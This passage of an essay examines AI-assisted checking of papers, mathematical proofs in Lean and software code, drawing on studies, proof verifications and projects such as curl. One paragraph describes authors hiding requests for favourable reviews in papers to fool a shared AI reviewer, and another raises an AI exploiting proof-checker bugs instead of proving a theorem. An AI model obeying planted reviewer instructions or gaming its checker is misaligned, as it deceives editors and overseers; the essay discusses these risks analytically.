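Human referees vary in what they notice. Suppose 100 papers misuse the same statistical test, each goes to a different referee, and each referee has a 40% chance of noticing. The referees would catch about 40 of the papers, and editors would soon learn to look for the problem in the others. Suppose instead that one AI model reviews all 100 papers and detects this misuse either every time or never. If the chance that it can detect the misuse is 40%, the average number caught is still 40, but there is a 60% chance that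 it misses the problem in all 100 papers and no editor hears of it.

Having journals share one AI reviewer also has an advantage. If someone discovers what the model misses, its developer may be able to correct it, and journals could then cheaply review all the old papers again. Nobody could retrain thousands of human referees that quickly. But the model's own reviews won't help anyone discover the problem.

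Using several AI models might help, since the models in Hamroun's test differed so much in how many flaws they found. But Scalene (2026) describes research in which AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than human referees' did, so a panel of AI models would offer fewer perspectives than a panel of people. According to Scalene (2025), Giorgio Gilestro similarly warned in *Nature* that AI reviews drift towards the average and lose useful human variation.

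A dishonest author could also exploit a shared AI reviewer by hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper, much as ICML hid its own instructions. A trick that works on one journal's system would work on every journal that uses the same system. The title of Ananya (2026), *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, suggests that this is a realistic concern.

King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official AI prompt. Authors would revise their papers against it and submit the AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. In the version Turner describes, the editor would also get a second AI review from a secret prompt and call in human referees for hard cases. The secret prompt would make it harder for authors to tailor a paper to the public one. But if the same model is used for both reviews, it may miss the same flaw twice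 and the paper won't look like a hard case, so editors would also need to send some apparently easy papers to human referees.

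## AI proofs in mathematics: checking what few colleagues can read

Mathematics referees have to decide whether a claim follows from its proof, while referees in most fields judge whether the evidence is good enough. One false step can invalidate a proof, and long proofs can take years to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, that relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. The journal published the paper in 2005, and Hales's team finished a fully computer-checked version in 2014.

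Authors can be unsure of their own proofs too. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his. Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. According to Lean (2026), the team made only minor corrections and did the work without fully understanding the proof. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains that he took up Lean because he no longer trusted many human colleagues on technical details.

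### AI proofs in ordinary prose

Early in 2026, even specialists found it hard to judge AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. That February, eleven mathematicians ran an exercise called First Proof. They posted ten questions from their own research, which they had solved but not published, and released the answers about a week later. OpenAI first thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, then changed its mind about one after the organisers and other mathematicians commented. Google DeepMind had experts assess six answers from its system Aletheia. A majority accepted every answer, but the experts disagreed about one.

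Those were good conditions for checking, because there were only ten questions and the people who had solved them were available to comment. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of those three did. Mathematicians can hardly have read all of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code closely in a month, so the low number of retractions is not good evidence that few of them contain errors.

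### What Lean checks

In formal verification, the author writes a proof in a language so precise that a program can check every step. This short Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
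```

The first line defines "even": a whole number n is even if some k exists with n = 2k. The next two lines state the theorem, and the last three prove it:

1. Since a is even, call half of it k, so that a = 2k.
2. Since b is even, call half of it m, so that b = 2m.
3. Then k + m is half of a + b, because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. If the author had written k + m + 1 in the last line, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

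The kernel doesn't check whether the first line matches what people mean by "even". If that line had n = k instead of n = 2 * k, every number would count as even, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the statement.

People also have to look for extra axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the hard part of an argument to be an axiom, or fill a gap with Lean's placeholder, "sorry". A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so either is easy to find. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal.

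This changes how much a human checker has to read. In the example, the proof is about as long as the statement, but for a hard theorem the proof can be millions of times longer.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

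The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four requirements.

The formal statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had proved the version in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

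The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the trivial zeros, and the function is undefined at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a refereed paper, described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, so the people who wrote the statement couldn't have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument.

The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and they all got the same file when they exported the raw proof.

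The theorem that the code proves must also be the one in Mathlib, not something else with the same name. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.

Finally, the proof itself has to be valid. Volunteers checked it with Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. They ran the checkers on the exported file, which can't execute commands, in case the original code was malicious.

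Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did his own checks, and repeated them when Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to write a much shorter version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results:

| | Original, 20 November | Compact version, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
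| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Compiles without errors | Yes | Yes |
| Axioms used | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Kernels that accepted it in Rubinstein's checks | Two | Six |

Both versions also prove the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Anthropic's team also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines. The compact version is less than half a percent as long as the 17-million-line original, so most of the original was evidently unnecessary.

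Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The AI only helped to run the programs, and the kernels determined the result by fixed rules. When Amir Mostafavi ran his ChatGPT brief through other chatbots to look for errors, the chatbots themselves did the checking. Sutherland also published the logs and the exported proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so a sceptic can repeat the checks without AI.

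### Whether the checkers could all be wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can contain bugs. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had to explain bugs in theirs in August 2026, and AI agents had become very good at finding such weaknesses. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

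Checking a proof with several kernels is a kind of double reading, and it works only if the kernels don't share flaws. A programming error in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another that a different person wrote in a different language. But if Lean's underlying logic were flawed, every kernel that implemented it correctly would accept the same false proofs. In the pair model's terms, *r* would be 1 for those proofs, no matter how many kernels people ran.

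Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel verified the proof. De Moura points out that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

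When Alpöge released his proof, the versions of these two checkers that came with Lean could not check it because they didn't support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the entire proof in just over three minutes. Few mathematical results of any length have been checked this strictly, since an invalid proof would have passed only if several programs by different people, including one with a proof of its own reliability, had all wrongly accepted it.

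### Proving the wrong theorem

As the kernels become more reliable, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the statements. Buzzard's post gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof.

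Statements can also be too long to read comfortably. The AI company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To know what its code proves, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena reports no human who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is decent evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it too easy to prove.

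A correct formal theorem may not be the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main result. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a busy referee who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the computer had checked everything, much as lawyers used to assume that a complete citation referred to a real case.

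In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts warn against formalising all of mathematics in a hurry (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They write that such a project, if done poorly, would at best waste resources and would more likely do "lasting damage". They support formalisation done well and are generally optimistic about AI. A bad definition in a shared library, for example, could do lasting damage because every later theorem that uses it could be correct and still be about the wrong thing.

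### Yang–Mills: when the author also sets the test

Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces them to work by Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills in 1954. Physicists have used them ever since, without a proof that the quantum versions are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, about the lightest particle's mass, remained open.

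OpenAI gave the material to five outside physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. It set up similar groups for two other results. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the groups were to verify the proofs, explain them in readable form, check whose earlier work the proofs used and decide how to release them.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how the five committee members spent their first weeks checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills, so they had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

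The mathematical community had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, but for Yang–Mills, OpenAI supplied both the proof and the formal theorem it was checked against. That theorem fell short of the prize problem, and no proof-checking kernel could have revealed this, because a kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. The committee caught the error because its members knew the subject well enough to see what was missing. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

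### Understanding a proof

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute called the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and it is not rushing to award the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explains that the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The rules were written when computers were much less able to check proofs, but the institute thinks their principles still hold.

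This delay has a purpose even though the proof is known to be correct, because mathematicians read proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere. They learn very little about how to prove other theorems from a proof that nobody understands.

Several people have started to explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and shows where the difficulty lies. The proof has one hard estimate, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory, and two better-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide for number theorists, which had grown to 265 pages two days after the announcement. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements in classical language. It doesn't fully prove any of them, though the Lean code covers the whole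 argument.

The guide is in ordinary prose, so mathematicians will have to check it by reading it themselves. If AI writes most of the explanations as well as the proofs, a mistaken explanation could circulate for some time, because the Lean proof guarantees the theorem but not the explanation of why it is true.

Researchers understood another result from October much faster. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can meet a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them, and held that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

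A new, simpler proof by someone else is a very good check, because its authors have to understand why the result is true and other people get something they can read. The compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less useful because its authors worked with the same AI and kept the proof as code. The refutation may also have been easier to simplify because it rests on a faster algorithm, which a computer scientist can take apart and rebuild.

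### Credit and responsibility

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether it credits the people whose ideas it uses. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature may reuse someone's method without acknowledging it. The Yang–Mills committee concluded that OpenAI's submission had not properly credited the earlier work its construction depends on. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to the people who did that work, because mathematicians get jobs and grants largely through such credit.

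Even two well-documented announcements can leave the credit unclear. In September OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that both projects relied heavily on Lean, but Fortnow, who wrote the post, was still trying to work out what had happened between the groups.

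Mathematicians are also experimenting with how to take responsibility for a proof they didn't find. An August 2026 paper on the zeta function lists Claude (2026) as its author. According to a note on its first page, the argument and its verification are the AI's, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and "take responsibility for its communication". Colleagues with a question therefore know whom to ask, but Furman and Alpöge promise less than authors usually do, because a human author normally answers for the argument as well.

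### Models that outsiders can't use

According to DoNews, OpenAI's October results came from an internal model. Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. Mathematicians outside these companies couldn't use the models, so they couldn't measure how often the models fail, ask them why they took a particular step, or try them on their own problems.

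Mathematicians without AI could still check the results, which sets mathematics apart from the other professions considered so far. They can download Lean for free, read the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis and run the proof through the kernels that check it. An unaided radiologist has no comparable way to confirm that an AI was right about a faint shadow.

The main practical obstacle is hardware. Repeating the full comparison on Alpöge's original proof takes roughly 100 GB of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, ran into this problem earlier in the year, when Anthropic asked him to look at its own formalisation of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard's computer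 ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, so he was checking the company's work on equipment it had provided. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein avoided relying on a company's equipment by using his university's servers, and other people reproduced the results elsewhere.

Mathematicians who pay for a leading AI model can now use it to formalise their own papers. Mitchell Taylor does this with his research and explains how in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). If the practice spreads, referees without AI could benefit as much as authors who have it. These referees could run the checker, compare the formal statement with the one in the paper, and spend the rest of their time on whether the result is new and interesting. Authors without a subscription might fare worse, because editors could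 begin to distrust unformalised proofs.

Access to the proofs has also been contentious. The Yang–Mills committee at first withheld everything OpenAI had sent it, while mathematicians pressed for publication. In early November it promised to release the Lean code within about a week, with 1,147 pages of material to follow later, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The code came out on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

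On 25 November the committee released the rest. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because it lets readers see a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The weak test theorem and the missing credit support their view. But they accept that physicists should decide on such a policy openly, and until then they will publish without delay whatever they receive. They marked each newly released item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. Outsiders can now read the material sooner but have to do more checking themselves.

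## Software: reviewing code that AI helped to write

Mathematicians can rely on a proof assistant's kernel to check an AI's proof because someone has written down exactly what the proof should establish. Few programs have such an exact specification. A programmer who proposes a change usually explains its purpose in a few sentences, and a colleague has to judge whether the new code achieves that purpose without breaking anything else.

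The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines to remove and the lines to add. If the reviewer approves, the author merges the change into the shared code. Here is an invented example from a billing program:

```
- if days_late > 30:
+ if days_late >= 30:
      charge_late_fee(customer)
```

Customers would now pay a late fee from the 30th day instead of the 31st. Both versions run, and both may pass the program's automatic tests. To approve the change, the reviewer has to know what the customers' contracts say and whether the rest of the program counts days in the same way. These three lines don't show either, so the reviewer has to work out what the author intended and whether it was right. An author who wrote the line by hand can normally explain it, but one who accepted it from an AI system along with 900 others may not be able to.

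### Planted errors and a list from GPT-4

The most direct experiment comparing reviewers with and without AI is already old. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers told them an AI had written.

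| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review supplied | None supplied | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

If developers and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, a developer with GPT-4's review should have found about 1 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 71% of them. Developers with the review found 50%, the same as those working alone. They probably searched less for themselves, since they kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had picked out, though GPT-4 might just have found the problems that people would have found anyway. The additional problems they reported were mostly minor, and the review saved them no time.

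These numbers are small, and by Tufano and colleagues' regression, GPT-4's review could have anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a given problem. The developers were also reading whole unfamiliar programs, the longest of them 528 lines, instead of changes to code they knew.

Developers in the third condition, who got a complete list, passed it on almost intact. This suggests that as AI reviews improve, the final reviews should too, even if the human adds little. Tufano and colleagues propose showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. The German mammography alerts and ICLR's feedback to referees followed the same order for the same reason.

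### What AI reviewers find now

AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull requests that contained them. An AI reviewer got credit if the bug appeared among its five most serious comments. The best system from February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and the best from July, built on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%.

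Half of these were bugs that a human reviewer had caught before the change was merged. The other half had got past the original review and were found later. The July system caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can add something to a human one.

The AI missed 35.8% of the bugs that people had missed and 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught, which gives an estimated correlation (*r*) of about 0.17 between human and AI misses. Two German radiologists reading the same mammograms had roughly the same correlation. As with the mammograms, the true figure could be higher, because the collection can't include bugs that nobody has ever found.

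Another reason for caution is that the bugs come from public projects, so a model's training data may have included the later fixes. Yang and colleagues removed the later history from the files they supplied but couldn't remove it from the training data, so they repeated the test on 800 changes from one company's private code. Performance fell there by as much as 25.5%. They attribute part of the fall to the company's bugs, more of which were impossible to recognise without knowing the project.

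The AI reviewers also did worse on large pull requests and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program. Some took misleading descriptions or comments by the code's author at face value. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many useless comments a programmer would have to read for each bug found.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows on a small scale why knowledge of the project matters so much. The researchers planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude found every textbook error, such as a wrong leap-year rule, on every attempt. When a bug was visible only to someone who knew the conventions of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known values. In all five attempts, Claude flagged something else and said the calculation was correct.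 The late-fee example poses the same problem, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the contract has nothing to compare the code with.

People and AI also comment on different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with the original human reviews. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people had suggested, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. It would therefore have added some good advice to the human reviews, but would have missed most of the reviewers' suggestions if it had replaced them.

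### Larger changes at Salesforce

Companies have had to review more code as well as different code. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that AI tools helped increase the volume of code at Salesforce, a business software company, by about 30%. Pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines, five times the length Google tries to keep to. The wait for review grew each quarter.

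The time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off and in some cases fell, although larger changes should take longer to review. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer really engaging with these changes, and that the company's "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee" was weakening. In the volume model's terms, the amount of work rose while the detection rate fell. Their explanation is probably right, though long AI-written changes may also contain a lot of repetitive code that is quick to read. They don't report how many more defects reached customers.

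Salesforce responded by building a system called Prizm, which does some of the reviewer's reconstruction:

1. It groups related changes by their apparent purpose, so that a reviewer sees a new button and the code behind it together even if they are in distant files.
2. It adds the background, such as the task the author was assigned, earlier pull requests and past defects.
3. It marks possible security and design problems at the exact line, with reasons that the reviewer can check.

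The analysis can take up to five minutes for a large pull request, so Prizm runs it in the background. Authors can also get its comments while they are still writing the code. A human still decides whether to approve the pull request.

The second step is probably the most valuable. A summary based on the code alone could correctly report that the late fee now starts on day 30, but the reviewer would still not know whether it should. If Prizm puts the original request beside the change, the reviewer can compare them. But Appajodu and Boyapati describe their own company's product, and they give no figures on whether reviewers who use it catch more errors.

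### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviews with 24 others, most of whom did an unusual amount of reviewing. The typical survey participant spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Of the 322 who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they put extra effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem.

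Some reviewers welcomed this, because AI had already removed the small errors and left them the interesting questions. Others had been forced into it by the volume of code, or by authors who submitted AI-written code without taking much responsibility for it. Authors also discussed their designs with reviewers less often beforehand, since they could easily have AI build something and see whether it worked. The reviewer may then be the first person besides the author to consider whether the change is a good idea, and by then rejecting it means throwing away finished code.

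Developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it any easier to keep up with pull requests. This doesn't prove that AI review saves no time, because the developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try it. But *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in randomised trials of a tool that drafted fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the drafts, apparently because they felt obliged to check them too. The delay disappeared when the company showed the drafts to the code's authors but collapsed them for reviewers.

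Only about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues invited took the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also records how reviewers think their work has changed, but not how many bugs they found or missed.

### Changes that nobody seems to have read

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by AI agents changed slightly fewer lines than human ones, were merged faster and attracted more comments, though the differences were negligible in practice. So the size of Salesforce's 1,000-line pull requests may be due as much to how its engineers used AI as to the technology.

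A quick merge can also mean that nobody looked very hard. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By at least one person | 5,350 | 16% |

A maintainer (someone who looks after a project and decides what goes into it) can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the first row overstates how much code went in unread. Even so, a person visibly took part in reviewing fewer than one pull request in six. When an AI agent wrote the change and another AI system was the only reviewer, both may have missed the same errors, particularly if they used the same model.

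Reviewers seem to check code just as carefully when they believe AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers planted faults in human-written code, labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and tracked reviewers' eyes. Reviewers scrutinized the labelled code as much as the same code without a label, and spent more time on it. However, they were in an experiment and didn't have other pull requests waiting.

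### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon's online store had just had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, repeats the newspaper's account of an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, and Amazon's reply that no such approval is required. In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI "false".

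Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to a run of incidents at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague who read only the resulting change might not have spotted the problem, because the mistake was in what the engineer believed about the system.

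Sources agree more that Amazon tightened its checks in some form. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV repeats a *Business Insider* report of a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to get two reviews for any change to about 335 critical systems. After a separate incident in December, Amazon's cloud division said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, according to The Stack.

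A rule based on how critical the system is seems easier to enforce than one based on who used AI, which depends on engineers admitting that they used it. ICML's experience with referees suggests that many wouldn't. A rule based on AI use would also put the extra work on the people with the least time for it. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of four juniors, who each submit five changes a week. At half an hour per change, reviewing takes ten hours a week. If AI lets each junior submit eight changes, it takes 16 hours, and that time comes from the engineers who seem to gain most from using AI themselves.

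### Learning to find out why code fails

Senior reviewers learned much of what they know by making mistakes as junior programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI does the difficult part. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had to build two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other group did not. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

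The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, where people had to recognise that code was wrong and work out why. Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers need this skill. Someone who writes code with AI can run it, see it fail and ask for another version. A reviewer gets code that already runs and passes its tests, and has to imagine when it would fail. Knowing how to write correct code from scratch helps less, because the author or the AI has already produced something that looks correct. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

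Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven participants asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their errors. They had the lowest average, 24%, and were also slower than the rest. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that these groups are tiny and that Shen and Tamkin didn't formally test the differences between them. The people who asked conceptual questions may also have already been stronger programmers.

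Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up with practice. The trial also didn't test deskilling in the sense used for the Polish endoscopists, since nobody had any skill with Trio to lose. The gap is closer to the concern about trainees who never learn to search properly.

Junior programmers used to fill such gaps partly through code review, by reading good code and getting comments on their own. In Newman and colleagues' survey, half the developers said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to program, while 28% disagreed. If juniors have more gaps and review does less to fill them, a company could end up with fewer good reviewers, and it would notice only when its current ones left.

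### curl and the strangers' reports

In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and send a correction or a warning. The maintainers who review them are often volunteers, and they can't control how many they receive. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is installed on billions of phones, cars and servers. Seven people handle its security reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has written about how AI affects those reports since before AI became useful.

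From 2019, curl paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit. This worked well for the first five and a half years. Of 477 reports, 73 described a vulnerability and another 92 described an ordinary bug. Most of the others were so obviously wrong that the team could dismiss them in minutes.

AI made the bad reports harder to dismiss. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts, Stenberg describes long, well-written reports of problems that didn't exist. By July 2025 about a fifth of submissions were plainly AI-generated nonsense, and only about 5% of all reports were real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour and sometimes as long as three hours, and some team members had only three hours a week for curl. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team would have spent about 10 person-hours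 on reports for every real vulnerability at the old rate of 15%, and about 30 at 5%.

Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying for reports, after more than $100,000 in rewards and 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He also moved the reporting to GitHub, but soon regretted it. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to the previous platform, HackerOne, from 1 March, without rewards.

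Nonsense reports then almost disappeared. By April, though, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, as in the years before AI (*High-Quality Chaos* (2026)). Nearly everyone submitting reports now used AI. In May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

Ending the rewards can't explain most of this, because removing the money should have reduced the number of reports, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. In etn.se's *New problem*, he said the main reason was better tools. If so, the flood of true reports in 2026 came from the same technology that had produced the flood of false ones in 2025.

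Valid reports took more work than false ones. The team could simply reject a false report, but for a real vulnerability somebody had to write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared, judge its severity and publish a warning. At one report a day and a 15% success rate, that comes to four or five vulnerabilities a month, compared with about one before. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The share of valid reports had returned to normal, so anyone looking only at that figure would have thought the problem was over.

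curl's users benefited all the same. Each of these vulnerabilities was already in the code, and an attacker with the same tools could have found it. None of the recent ones was rated above medium severity. AI has also made some of the checking easier, because reports now often include a small program that triggers the bug, so the team can see it happen.

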